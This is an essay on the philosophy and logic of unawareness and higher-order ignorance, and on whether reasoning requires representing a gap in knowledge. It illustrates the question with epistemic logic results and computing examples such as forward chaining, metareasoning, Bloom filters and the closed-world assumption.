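People can know that they don't know whether p only if they have thought of p. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Before that, she could not have known this, because she had never thought of AIDS. So merely asking someone a question can make them aware of a gap in their knowledge.

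Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish unawareness caused by inattention from unawareness caused by lacking the relevant concepts. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes points out to Inspector Gregory that a dog did nothing in the night. Gregory hadn't been attending to this, but he had the concepts he needed and understood Holmes immediately. The family record, by contrast, lacks the concept of blood type, and typing the words in does not supply it.

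Unawareness also has different effects from uncertainty. In an example Schipper discusses, a firm's shares are worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would reduce each share's value by $20, but not of a possible innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. If each considers their own possibility 50% likely, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110, so both are happy to trade at $100. Well-known theorems rule out this kind of trade between people who start from the same probabilities and differ only in their information.

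Fagin and Halpern introduced the first formal logic of awareness in 1988. They took the possible-worlds account of knowledge and added, for each world, a list of the statements the agent is aware of. What the agent knows on the possible-worlds account counts as implicit knowledge, and it is explicit only if the statement is also on the agent's list. Halpern and Rêgo (2006) say in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that the list might contain the statements whose basic terms the agent is familiar with, or those whose truth the agent can work out within a certain time.

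Such lists let us keep a weaker form of negative introspection: if an agent does not know that p *and is aware of p*, then it knows that it does not know that p. This fits the doctor both before and after someone asks her about AIDS. Schipper has reservations about implicit knowledge. When the list leaves out only things that the agent has never conceived of, he compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity but regretting that he was not aware of it. Implicit knowledge makes more sense when the list leaves out conclusions that the agent could reach but hasn't yet.

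In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini tried to define unawareness in terms of knowledge, without using lists. On their definition, an agent is unaware of p if it does not know that p and does not know that it does not know (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp). This definition works for the record and Cal's blood type, and it makes negative introspection equivalent to being aware of everything.

But the investor fits the definition too, since he neither knows that the firm is profitable nor knows that he doesn't know. Yet he is not unaware of the firm's profitability, because he is counting on it. Holliday concludes that the definition can't be right for overconfident people, and it seems better to treat unawareness and false conviction as separate ways that negative introspection can fail.

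### An impossibility result

Modica and Rustichini also ran into a formal difficulty. As *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1999), their later paper, describes it, they had found that ordinary rules of inference force a choice between full awareness and full unawareness. Dekel and colleagues proved a more general result, which does not depend on defining unawareness in terms of knowledge. They considered standard state-space models, which represent anything an agent might know as a set of possible worlds, or states. They made three assumptions about unawareness:

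- **Plausibility:** an agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** an agent never knows, of any particular thing, that it is unaware of it.
- **AU introspection:** an agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They combined these with necessitation, the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose that an agent is unaware of p, and let u be the statement "the agent is unaware of p". By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of u. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know u. But by KU introspection it never knows u, so "the agent does not know u" is true in every state. By necessitation, the agent knows this, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore cannot be unaware of anything.

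Replacing necessitation with another common assumption, that agents know whatever follows from each thing they know, does not help. An agent that is unaware of even one thing would then know nothing.

People are obviously unaware of some things, so the proof shows that something is wrong with the models. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of standard models: every state settles every statement as true or false, and the agent's attitude to a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest giving up the first. A state has to describe both how the world might be and how it seems to the agent, and a description of the world as the record represents it should not mention blood types. Fagin and Halpern's lists avoid the contradiction by giving up the second feature, because two statements can be true in exactly the same states while only one is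 on the agent's list.

Fritz and Lederman challenge the three assumptions about unawareness. They point out that some states are in a model only to represent what an agent considers possible, and they see no reason why the assumptions should hold in those states too. If the assumptions need to hold only in the states that represent situations we want to describe, then a standard model with just three states can represent unawareness.

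Holliday objects to plausibility, using a variant of Fitch's statement. Let f be "p is true, I am aware of p, and I do not know p". No agent can know f, so "I do not know f" is true in every state. In a standard model this makes it the same proposition as "it is raining or it is not raining", which everyone knows. Plausibility then implies that everyone is aware of f. But surely someone can know that it is either raining or not without having thought of f.

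It isn't clear which repair is best, but none of them requires an agent to know precisely what it is unaware of. If reasoning required representing everything one lacks, nobody could reason, because everybody is unaware of something. So the necessity claim has to be about particular gaps, most plausibly the question that a reasoner is working on.

### Ignorance of ignorance

Even people who have a question in mind can be ignorant of their ignorance, as the investor is. In *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Kit Fine shows that, on certain assumptions, they can never know that they are in this position.

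He calls someone ignorant whether p if they know neither that p is true nor that it is false. They are second-order ignorant if they are ignorant whether they are ignorant whether p. He assumes the truth principle and positive introspection, in a logic where agents also know what follows from their knowledge. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Second-order ignorance implies ordinary ignorance. If you knew the answer, then by positive introspection you would know that you knew it, and so you would know that you were not ignorant.
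2. So if you are second-order ignorant whether p, then you are ignorant whether p and do not know that you are.
3. That has the form "q is true and I do not know it", where q is "I am ignorant whether p". By Fitch's proof, you cannot know it.
4. If you knew that you were second-order ignorant, you would also know what follows from it in step 2. So you cannot know that you are second-order ignorant.

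You also can't know that you are not second-order ignorant, because you are, and you can't know something false. So you don't know whether you are second-order ignorant, which makes you third-order ignorant, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. For any question, only three situations are possible: you know the answer, you know that you are ignorant of it, or you are ignorant at every level. Fine compares the last to a black hole from which there is "no epistemic escape".

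*A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) places Fitch's and Fine's results in one hierarchy. If ignorance means not knowing a fact, people cannot know of their own ignorance even at the first level. If it means not knowing whether something is true, they can know of it at the first level but not at the second.

Fine argues that people could not always discover that they do not know the answer to a question by listing everything they know and seeing that the answer is missing. They would also have to know that the list was complete, and his result shows that sometimes they could not.

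The result depends heavily on positive introspection. Fine shows that without it, any pattern of ignorance across the levels is consistent, and people can know that they are second-order ignorant. If negative introspection is added to positive introspection, all ignorance is known and the black hole disappears.

Philosophers disagree about positive introspection. A nervous student who remembers the date of a battle but thinks she is guessing may well know the date without knowing that she knows it. *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (Carter, 2018) argues that we should expect exceptions even on theories of knowledge that appeal to what is normal, which had seemed especially favorable to the principle. The principle also seems wrong for animals, since a dog may know where its bowl is without knowing that it knows. So Fine's result is most relevant to creatures and machines that keep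 track of what they know.

### Knowing that there are gaps without knowing which

People apparently do know that they have gaps they haven't noticed. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things the doctor isn't, and that some of these could help the patient. But the doctor probably cannot name any of them, since anyone who can name a thing is aware of it.

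Two formulas show the difference. Let Ax mean "the doctor is aware of x", and let ∃x mean "there is some x such that":

- K(∃x ¬Ax): the doctor knows that there is something she is unaware of.
- ∃x K(¬Ax): there is some particular thing that the doctor knows she is unaware of.

In Halpern and Rêgo's logic, the first can be true when the second is false. Halpern (2009) acknowledges in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that this logic could not describe someone who is unsure whether she is unaware of anything. Schipper describes a later version that solves this by letting worlds differ in which statements they contain. The doctor can then consider it possible that there is something more to think of, and also possible that there isn't.

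Fine proved that his result holds for whole subjects as well as single questions. For example, people can't know that a given list of questions includes one about which they are second-order ignorant. But his logic describes people who have every question on the list in mind and draw every consequence of what they know, whereas the doctor couldn't list any of the questions she is missing.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, argue that people can't deduce that there are things they have never thought of. In their model of games, players believe whatever is true in every course of play they consider possible. Those courses contain only what the players are already aware of, so players can never come to believe that they are missing something.

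Grant and Quiggin think that players can infer by induction that they are unaware of some possibilities. Everyone has learned of possibilities that had never occurred to them. If this has kept happening, it will probably happen again, so there are probably things one is unaware of now. A person can also notice that everyone else is unaware of something and infer that she is unlikely to be the only exception. Such reasoning can stop the sale of the firm. A buyer who has been surprised before may suspect that the owner knows of a problem the buyer hasn't thought of, and refuse to buy at $100. Taken too far, the same caution would prevent people from doing anything, so Grant and Quiggin suggest using it only to rule out actions that past experience suggests will have unforeseen consequences.

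Smithson recommends spending time with people whose knowledge is very different from one's own, because they can point out what one has missed. He adds that most people instead choose friends who share their blind spots.

A program could make the inductive inference from its own history. Suppose the family record's program logs every question it can't interpret. Over a year, not counting misspellings, 40 of 1,000 questions use a term, such as "blood type", that the owners later have to add. If people keep asking similar kinds of questions, about 4% of next year's will probably use terms that the record still lacks. The program derives this forecast, since no log entry contains it, although someone could also type "this record is incomplete" at the top of the file. The forecast could be wrong, since the owners may already have added every term that anyone will use.

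## Whether reasoning requires a represented gap

The family record's program would be reasoning about its own gaps if it forecast them from a log. The necessity claim is much more general: whatever a system reasons about, it has to represent something it lacks. The argument for this is short:

1. Anyone who reasons is trying to answer a question, and so holds that question open.
2. To hold a question open is to represent its answer as missing.
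3. So anyone who reasons represents something that they lack.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and both fit many ordinary cases. Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 keeps the problem in mind while she works and stops when she has the product. Without the problem in mind, it is hard to see why she would add those particular partial products. One can resist the argument by finding reasoning that answers no question, or by denying that having a question means representing anything as missing.

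### Searching for what one does not know

A puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno* seems to show that nobody can search for anything. If you already know what you are looking for, you don't need to search. If you don't know it, you can't know what to look for, and you wouldn't recognize it if you found it.

In *Ignorance and investigation*, Haas and Vogt reply that the puzzle treats people who lack knowledge as if they had nothing in mind. People usually have some views about what they are investigating, and they can turn how things seem to them into hypotheses to test.

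A question also specifies what would answer it. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, follows a common view in linguistics that links each question with a set of possible answers. "Did Rover break the vase?" has two, that he did and that he didn't, while "Who broke the vase?" has one for each suspect. A person can know the possible answers without knowing which is true. Similarly, someone looking for the prime factors of 1,591 knows how to check a guess, so she will recognize 37 and 43 when she tries them. This fits with Fitch's proof, which implied that people can know of a particular gap only in the form of a question.

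Some questions give much less guidance. Haas and Vogt describe a person who knows nothing about evolutionary biology but notices that she has no clear idea how kinds of living things differ, or whether some no longer exist. She knows roughly where the gap in her knowledge is but can't say what would fill it. This may still be enough for her to start asking useful questions. Socrates, in contrast, could not have started investigating dinosaurs, because he had never heard of them.

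So a search needs something that specifies its target, but this may be less than a represented gap. A simple program can find a factor of 1,591 by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder, which happens at 37. The test for a remainder specifies the target, and the program's continued running is a gap signal, because it runs only until it finds a factor. But nothing in the program represents the question as unanswered.

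### Holding a question open

People who investigate something seem to do more than run a test until it succeeds. Friedman tries to describe what they do in her account of suspended judgment, the neutral state of someone who has not made up their mind. She argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, not just a lack of belief. A rock has no belief about whether it will rain, and neither does a person who has never considered the matter, but neither of them is suspending judgment.

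Friedman thinks that this attitude is directed at a question. Some of the evidence is grammatical, since we can say that Alice suspends judgment about *whether* it will rain, but not that she suspends judgment *that* it will rain. The same is true of wondering, being curious and inquiring, which Friedman calls interrogative attitudes. She argues that all of them involve suspended judgment, so anyone who wonders who broke the vase suspends judgment about who broke it. She defended the link between suspension and questions again in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024).

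Friedman's account fits the difference between retrieving an answer from memory and working it out. She draws on psychological theories in which people answer a question in stages. They first decide whether the answer is likely to be in their memory. If so, they look for it there, and otherwise they try to work it out. On Friedman's view, they are genuinely inquiring only when they try to work it out.

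This is good support for the idea that inquirers treat a question as open. Whether they also represent its answer as missing depends on what suspended judgment is. According to *Friedman on suspended judgment*, a critical reply, people who suspend judgment about something believe that they have no belief about it either way, and intend to reach a judgment. If so, everyone who suspends judgment believes that they lack something, as the necessity claim requires.

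On Friedman's account, however, people who wonder who broke the vase are thinking about the vase and the suspects, and need not be thinking about themselves. Similarly, someone can believe that it is raining without believing that they believe it. A small child can presumably wonder where the cat is without thinking "I don't know where the cat is". The question is then open because of the kind of attitude the child has, not because the content of that attitude includes the claim that an answer is missing.

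One could still count the child's wondering as a represented gap. This makes the second premise much easier to accept, but it weakens the conclusion to little more than the claim that reasoners have questions.

The abstract of *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) proposes that the central state in inquiry is an intention to answer a question, and that curiosity and wonder are not essential. People don't usually intend to do what they think they have already done. This intention would therefore normally come with some sense that the answer is still to be found, but that doesn't make such a sense necessary for inquiry.

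Admitting ignorance is also different from holding a question open. Friedman points out that someone may answer a question with "I don't know" and never think about it again. That person has represented a gap, at least briefly, but isn't inquiring into anything.

### Asking what one already knows

If inquiring involves treating an answer as missing, it should be odd to inquire into something one knows. It does sound odd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won," and some philosophers conclude that nobody can wonder about what they know. Friedman disagrees. In her example, she knows that her keys are in her tennis bag but temporarily forgets, and spends 20 minutes wondering where they are. She argues that she must have known all along, because she learns nothing new when she remembers.

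She concludes that people can wonder about what they know but shouldn't. Under her Ignorance Norm, if you know the answer to a question, you ought not to have an interrogative attitude towards it. Someone who wonders about a question while knowing its answer treats it as both open and closed, so their attitudes conflict.

In *Wondering about What You Know*, Archer uses the example of the lost keys to argue against her. Wondering where you put your keys is often the best way to jog your memory, and sometimes the only way. It would also be reasonable to ask a friend who was there, even if you were sure that you would remember eventually. Forgetting may be a failure of some kind, but it doesn't follow that trying to remember is another one. Archer compares this to apologizing for hurting a friend's feelings, which isn't wrong even if hurting them was.

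Archer seems right about the norm, but the example of the lost keys does little to weaken the necessity claim. A person looking for her keys treats their location as unknown, so she represents a gap even though she has stored the knowledge. The program in the family record example does the same when its list of open questions is out of date.

Archer's other example is more of a problem. There is nothing wrong with wondering whether the bank is open if you believe that it is but aren't sure. If wondering required neutrality, as Friedman thinks, you would have conflicting attitudes. It seems more natural to say that you have an answer but lack certainty.

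People sometimes double-check what they already know. According to *Inquiry*, Jessica Brown argued in 2008 that in many such cases they *should* check. A standard example is a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased but looks at the patient's notes again before operating. Millson (2020), in *Seeking Confirmation*, treats such cases as a puzzle because it seems wrong to inquire into a question whose answer one already believes, but fine to seek confirmation of that belief.

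A simple solution is to drop the ban on inquiring while one believes an answer. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, defends a more permissive norm, which rules out inquiry only when it is rational to be sure that inquiring won't improve one's position on the question. The surgeon's second look can meet this norm, since it might expose a mistake or justify greater confidence.

Falbo's norm also allows inquiry into some questions that have no true answer. Friedman's example of a faulty question is what color Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Someone who knew nothing about Jefferson might ask it and discover that he had no Ferrari. They would have represented an answer as missing when none existed.

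Friedman anticipated the objection about double-checking. She replied that her norm identifies only one respect in which checking is inappropriate, and that other considerations may make it appropriate overall. She also argued that if inquiring into what one knows were never wrong, it would be hard to explain why it seems wrong for people who are fully aware that they know. But Falbo's norm seems able to explain this too, because such people can usually be sure that another check won't help.

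The second premise therefore needs weakening. Someone who has worked out that 37 × 48 is 1,776 might check it by subtracting 3 × 48 from 40 × 48. She already has the answer, so she needn't represent it as missing. At most, she represents her answer as something she could be surer of.

### Deriving everything with no question

Forward chaining, a method from computer science, is a more direct test of the premise that all reasoning tries to answer a question. A program goes through the entries in the family record without being given a question. Whenever some of them fit the rule about grandparents, it adds the conclusion to the file, and it repeats this until it finds nothing new to add.

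The program adds "Ann is Cal's grandparent" on its first pass and nothing on its second, so it stops. It derived the new entry even though nobody had asked about Cal's grandparents, and it never represented that question, or any other, as open.

A different program could start with the question "Who is Cal's grandparent?" and work backwards. It would look for Cal's parent, find Bob, then look for Bob's parent and find Ann. At each stage it would have a pending question with a blank where a name should go, and it would use that question to decide what to look up next. That question comes close to being a represented gap, and may be one. But both programs reach the same conclusion from the same facts and rule, so the pending question affects which steps the second program takes but not what it concludes.

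The forward-chaining program checks whether each conclusion is already in the file, and a defender of the necessity claim might point out that this check detects missing entries. But the program makes the check after it has derived the conclusion, so the check can't direct the derivation. If the check were removed and the program made exactly one pass, it would still derive that Ann is Cal's grandparent.

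The defender might also suggest that the program has a standing question about what follows from its entries. No part of the program represents this question, although the people who wrote it presumably had it in mind. If a designer's question were enough, a garden sieve would have a standing question too, because its designer wanted to know which stones were too big to fall through.

People also draw conclusions without seeming to ask anything. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives the example of someone who learns that it rained last night and immediately concludes that the streets are wet, without being aware of having had a question. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that inference is at its core a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the way the mind works. They are describing minds,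 so they needn't count the family record's entries as mental representations. But forward chaining has much the same structure, and their abstract does not make a question part of that core.

### Derivation without reasoning?

The defender's best reply is that the program derives conclusions but doesn't reason. One way to draw this distinction is the Taking Condition, which Boghossian proposed in 2014 and Smithies quotes in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Under this condition, people who infer something must take their premises to support their conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this.

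The condition is meant to separate inference from mere association. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought prompts the second, but he isn't inferring one from the other, because he doesn't treat his own fun as evidence that other people are suffering.

Boghossian is interested in inference as something we can hold people responsible for. On his account, inferring makes the premises your reason for believing the conclusion. Others can then judge whether the reason is good and whether you reasoned well. He therefore excludes machines, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning and at most blame the people who design, build or use them. He also excludes animals and the unconscious processes that produce vision.

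His account covers quick inferences like the one about the wet streets because, he argues, the aim and the taking are present tacitly. He compares the two to the rules for using a phone. A new user follows the rules consciously, while an experienced user no longer thinks about them but can usually recall them if something goes wrong.

The Taking Condition is controversial because it seems to start a regress. If you need to infer that your premises support your conclusion, that inference needs a taking of its own, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases people simply see that the conclusion follows, and need no further inference to act on what they see. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left can likewise do so without inferring anything. Wright (2012) thinks it is better to drop the condition. Smithies agrees that we don't need it to understand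 inference, and argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inferring.

Even if Boghossian is right that reasoning must satisfy the Taking Condition, it doesn't follow that reasoning requires a represented gap. Someone who takes "it rained" to support "the streets are wet" represents a connection between two statements, and can do so without representing any question as unanswered.

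Another part of Boghossian's account would help more. He thinks that people who infer are trying to figure out what they have reason to believe, which sounds like trying to answer a question. But for quick inferences, his main evidence that people have this aim is that a transition between thoughts without it would be no better than an association. Someone who thinks that built-in rules can distinguish inference from association has little reason to accept this.

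McHugh and Way (2018), in *What is Reasoning?*, offer an alternative that doesn't rely on taking. They think the purpose of reasoning is to get fitting attitudes, just as the purpose of building a house is to provide shelter. A belief is fitting if it is true, and an intention is fitting if what one intends is worth choosing.

They argue that following a rule isn't enough for reasoning. Someone with a fear of spiders might follow a rule of dropping any thought that a spider is nearby. This changes what the person believes, but it isn't reasoning, because the aim is to stay calm rather than to get things right.

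Their account also implies a practical difference between people and the forward-chaining program. Suppose someone mistakenly adds "Cal is Ann's parent" to the record. The program will derive that Ann is Cal's grandparent, that Bob is Ann's grandparent and that Cal is Bob's grandparent, and keep all three conclusions. A person would see that Ann can't be both Cal's child and Cal's grandparent, and would suspect one of the entries. McHugh and Way regard readiness to give up a premise as evidence that we aim at the truth when we reason.

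But they don't think this aim requires a represented gap either. They say that in standard cases people reason about a particular question, but in others their thinking has a direction even though they formulate no question. They also argue that people can be sensitive to whether a way of reasoning preserves truth without representing that it does. Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, finds their account an unsatisfying explanation of what is wrong with reasoning in a way one believes to be bad.

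Philosophers had independent reasons for restricting the word "reasoning" in these ways. They wanted to explain how inference differs from association, and why people can deserve criticism for reasoning badly. Boghossian stipulates that he is interested in this restricted notion. McHugh and Way say from the start that they mean conscious, active reasoning by a person, and set automatic information-processing aside.

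However, the reply mostly addresses a different question from the necessity claim, which was supposed to explain how any system could get from what it has to something it lacks. The forward-chaining program does this without representing a gap, so the claim is false of reasoning in the minimal sense. It might still be true of conscious human reasoning, but neither of these accounts shows that it is.

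### Choosing steps and knowing when to stop

Forward chaining works for the family record because so little follows from it. Most reasoners could draw far more conclusions than they have time for, so they have to choose which steps to take and when to stop. They may need some estimate of what they are missing to do this, even if reasoning in general doesn't require one.

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to make such choices, which they called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in one's decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved:

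value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of computing

The resulting rule in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) is to perform the computation with the highest value, and to stop thinking and act if none has a positive value.

Suppose a route planner has to choose between two roads. It has stored a travel time of 40 minutes for the main road. It has a detailed map of the back road but hasn't yet worked out how long that road takes. Past experience suggests that the back road is equally likely to take 30 minutes or 60. The average is 45, so if the planner had to choose immediately, it would choose the main road.

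Working out the time for the back road would delay the trip by one minute. There is a 50% chance that the answer is 30 minutes, in which case the planner would switch roads and save 10 minutes. Otherwise the answer is 60 minutes, and the planner would stay with the main road and save nothing. The expected saving is therefore 5 minutes, and the value of the computation is 5 − 1 = 4 minutes, so the planner should do it. It should then stop, because it would have both times and any further computation would take a minute and save nothing. If the first computation took 6 minutes, its value would be −1 minute, and the planner should choose the main road without doing it.

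*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that, with the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the time for the back road would be worth 5 minutes to the planner, and each computation takes one minute, so the planner should expect to perform at most 5 computations. This limit holds even if an exact answer would require working through hundreds of sections of road.

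To apply the rule, the planner has to represent what it hasn't worked out: the possible answers (30 and 60), their probabilities, and what it would do in each case. It then uses all this to decide its next step. This is a represented gap, or very close to one, and it is more detailed than just the thought that an answer is missing.

Sometimes the planner also has to consider what it would still lack after the next step. Suppose the main road takes 28 minutes, and the back road has two stretches, each of which takes either 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability. Working out the time for one stretch takes half a minute. If the first stretch takes 10 minutes, the expected time for the back road is 30 minutes, and if it takes 30, the expected time is 50. The main road still looks better in both cases, so a planner that evaluates only one computation at a time will find no benefit and stop.

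But if the first stretch takes 10 minutes, there is a 50% chance that the second does too, in which case the back road takes 20 minutes and saves 8. So after a good result on the first stretch, the second computation is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 minutes. The whole plan is worth half of 3.5, minus the half-minute for the first computation, or 1.25 minutes. *Selecting Computations* notes that a reasoner who looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change one's mind.

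These examples support the modest claim as advice about reasoning well, but they don't show that every limited reasoner follows it. A planner could perform exactly one computation for every trip. Its designers might have chosen that number after estimating what was usually missing, but the planner itself would make no such estimate.

The planner's loss from this depends on how much its trips vary. Suppose that computing the back road's time takes one minute, that this time is never stored, and that the main road always takes 40 minutes. On half of the trips, the back road takes either 30 minutes or 60, as before. On the other half it takes either 50 or 60, so computing can't change the decision. A planner that always computes gains 4 minutes on the first kind of trip and loses 1 on the second, for an average gain of 1.5. A planner that computes only when the result could change its decision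 gains 2 on average.

A gap signal that registered only whether the time was stored would not help the planner choose, because the time is missing on every trip. The planner needs to represent the possible answers and compare them with the main road. This comparison saves half a minute per trip, so if it takes longer than that, the planner does better to compute the time on every trip without first checking what it lacks.

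## Whether a system that does not reason can register what is missing

The route planner finds out what it hasn't computed by reasoning about possible travel times. According to the exclusivity claim, no system can represent what it lacks without being able to reason. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An absence is not an entry, so a store cannot contain its own gaps.
2. To find a gap, a system therefore has to perform a further operation on its store, such as comparing a question with the contents.
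3. That operation is reasoning.
4. So only a system that reasons can represent what it lacks.

The first two steps sound right, since nobody will find the missing fact about Dee's parents by reading the family record. The third step is harder to accept, because some very simple devices can also detect that something is missing.

### Devices that report an absence

Suppose a file holds 1,000 names in alphabetical order. To look for "Dee", a program compares it with the name in the middle, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats the process with the other half. After at most ten comparisons, it has either found the name or shown that it isn't there. The same operation produces both outcomes, so if finding a name this way is only a lookup, failing to find one can't be reasoning either. A defender of the third step could call both reasoning, but then every computerized phone directory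 reasons, and the argument loses the contrast between recall and reasoning that it started from.

Databases can also mark an absence with an entry. In a table with a row for each person and a column for their mother, a field with no value contains a marker called a null. If someone adds only Dee's name, the database can fill the other fields with nulls automatically, without anyone considering who Dee's mother is. Yet the row and column identify that question, and the null marks it as unanswered. A simple program could print a letter to everyone whose "mother" field contains a null. This looks like a represented gap, and since the null is an entry, it also counts against the first step.

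A null gets its meaning from people, but so does a stored fact such as "Ann is Bob's parent". If this dependence is a reason to deny that a null registers missing information, it is also a reason to deny that the entry records a fact. A null can also be ambiguous. In a "date of death" column, it could mean that nobody knows the date or that the person is still alive. Designers can remove this ambiguity by using two different markers.

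A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, can detect absences without keeping a list of names at all. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, explain how it works. For 1,000 names, with 10 bits per name, the steps are:

1. Start with a row of 10,000 bits, all set to 0.
2. Choose seven hash functions. Each is a fixed calculation that turns any name into a position in the row, and the positions are spread so evenly that they look random.
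3. For each of the 1,000 names, calculate its seven positions and set those bits to 1. If a bit is already 1, leave it.
4. To check a name, calculate its seven positions. If any of those bits is 0, the answer is "absent". If all seven are 1, the answer is "present".

Adding a name sets all seven of its bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0, so the answer "absent" is never wrong. The answer "present" can be, because other names may have set the same seven bits.

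Filling the filter sets a bit 7,000 times, and each time the chance of missing a particular bit is 1 − 1/10,000. The probability that the bit is still 0 at the end is therefore about e^(−0.7), or 0.497, and the probability that it is 1 is about 0.503. The chance that all seven bits are 1 for a name that isn't in the set is about 0.503⁷, or 0.8%, so the filter would wrongly accept about 80 out of 10,000 such names. Using more hash functions gives more chances of hitting a 0, but it also fills the row with 1s faster. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that errors are rarest when about half the bits are still 0, which here means using seven functions.

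So a Bloom filter is more reliable about what is missing than about what is there, as long as nobody deletes names from it. If someone removed Bob by setting his bits back to 0, one of those bits might also belong to Ann, and the filter would then wrongly give "absent" for her.

Bloom designed the filter for a program that hyphenates words. A few simple rules work for most words, but around 10% need a lookup in a table. Bloom suggested putting those words in the filter. If a word tests as absent, the program works out the hyphenation from the rules; otherwise it consults the table. A false "present" only leads to an unnecessary lookup. The filter therefore controls when the program derives an answer, although it derives nothing itself.

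All three devices detect only storage gaps. Suppose someone puts the family record's two facts about parents into a Bloom filter and checks it for "Ann is Cal's grandparent". The filter will almost certainly return "absent", which is correct, since there is no such entry. But the record doesn't lack the answer, because it follows from the two facts and the rule. A failed lookup or a null in a "grandparent" column would be just as misleading.

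### From "not found" to "false"

To find a derivation gap, a program has to search what it has stored and show that no answer follows from it. Computer scientists studied such searches in the 1970s, partly because they wanted programs to be able to answer "no". *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, people conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities.

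Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. In another of Reiter's examples, a file about four teachers and three students lists who teaches whom. It has entries for four of the 12 possible pairs, and two of those are for student B. If we ask who does *not* teach B, the natural answer is the other two teachers. But nothing in the file rules out that they teach B as well, so a strictly logical program names nobody. To get the natural answer, someone would have to store the eight negative facts too, and in most subjects negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

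Reiter's solution is the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats a simple statement such as "teacher c teaches B" as false if it can't prove it. Under the open-world approach, which does not make this assumption, the statement remains unsettled. The textbook chapter *Propositions and Inference* gives a practical reason for assuming completeness. Someone describing a building's wiring then only has to list which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken, and the system treats every other switch as down and every other breaker as working.

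In a file without rules, a statement can be proved only if it is stored there, so a failed lookup is enough to count it as false. Once the file has rules, a statement that isn't stored may still follow from them. If the family program treated every missing entry as false, it would count "Ann is Cal's grandparent" as false even though it could prove it. Reiter therefore counts a statement as false only if it doesn't follow from the file.

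A program needs some way to establish that a fact is missing. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes a rule that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Suppose a program has two facts, one about Ann and Bob and one about Bob and Cal, and no rule that produces conclusions about parents. Someone asks whether Ann is Dee's parent. The program compares the question with each fact and finds no match. Every possible proof has failed, so it answers "no".

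Checking whether Ann is Dee's *grandparent* takes more work, because the program has to use the rule about grandparents to find out that the rule doesn't help. The rule could prove it if Ann had a child who was Dee's parent. The program finds that Ann is Bob's parent, then tries to prove that Bob is Dee's parent and fails. The file lists no other children of Ann, so there is nothing else to try.

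The search for a proof may also never end. Suppose we add a rule to the record that one person is a relative of another if the second is a relative of the first. To check whether Ann is Dee's relative, a simple program would check whether Dee is Ann's relative, then whether Ann is Dee's, and so on forever. No proof exists, but the program can't establish this because it never finishes searching. In expressive enough logics, no method can determine in every case whether a proof exists.

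Clark also explains what would justify the "no". The negative conclusions from his rule all follow from a "completed" database, which treats the listed ways of being someone's parent as the only ways. For the family record, this would mean that one person is another's parent if and only if the two are Ann and Bob, or Bob and Cal, in that order. If different names also stand for different people, ordinary deduction shows that Ann is not Dee's parent. If she is, the completion is wrong, but it is still true that the program had no proof.

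The program registers a derivation gap, but Clark's rule immediately turns it into a fact about the family. Reiter says the closed-world assumption presumes that "There are no gaps in our knowledge", so people can't use it if they don't know whether a particular teacher teaches a particular student.

The closed-world assumption can even lead to contradiction. Suppose someone learns that either Ann or Bob is Dee's parent, but not which, and adds this to the record. With the open-world approach, the program can answer "Ann or Bob" when asked who Dee's parent is, which narrows the possibilities while showing that the answer is incomplete. With the closed-world assumption, the program can't prove that Ann is the parent, so it treats this as false, and it does the same for Bob. The record now implies both that one of them is Dee's parent and that neither is. Reiter proves that this can't happen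 in a consistent database if none of its statements offer alternatives in this way, and the original family record meets that condition.

A program could show the gap by running the test from *FLUX* and reporting that the question is open if neither the statement nor its opposite follows. It would be strange to deny that such a program reasons, since it applies the same rules it would use to derive an answer. This case supports the exclusivity claim much better than a failed lookup does, but only for derivation gaps.

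### Concluding something from not believing it

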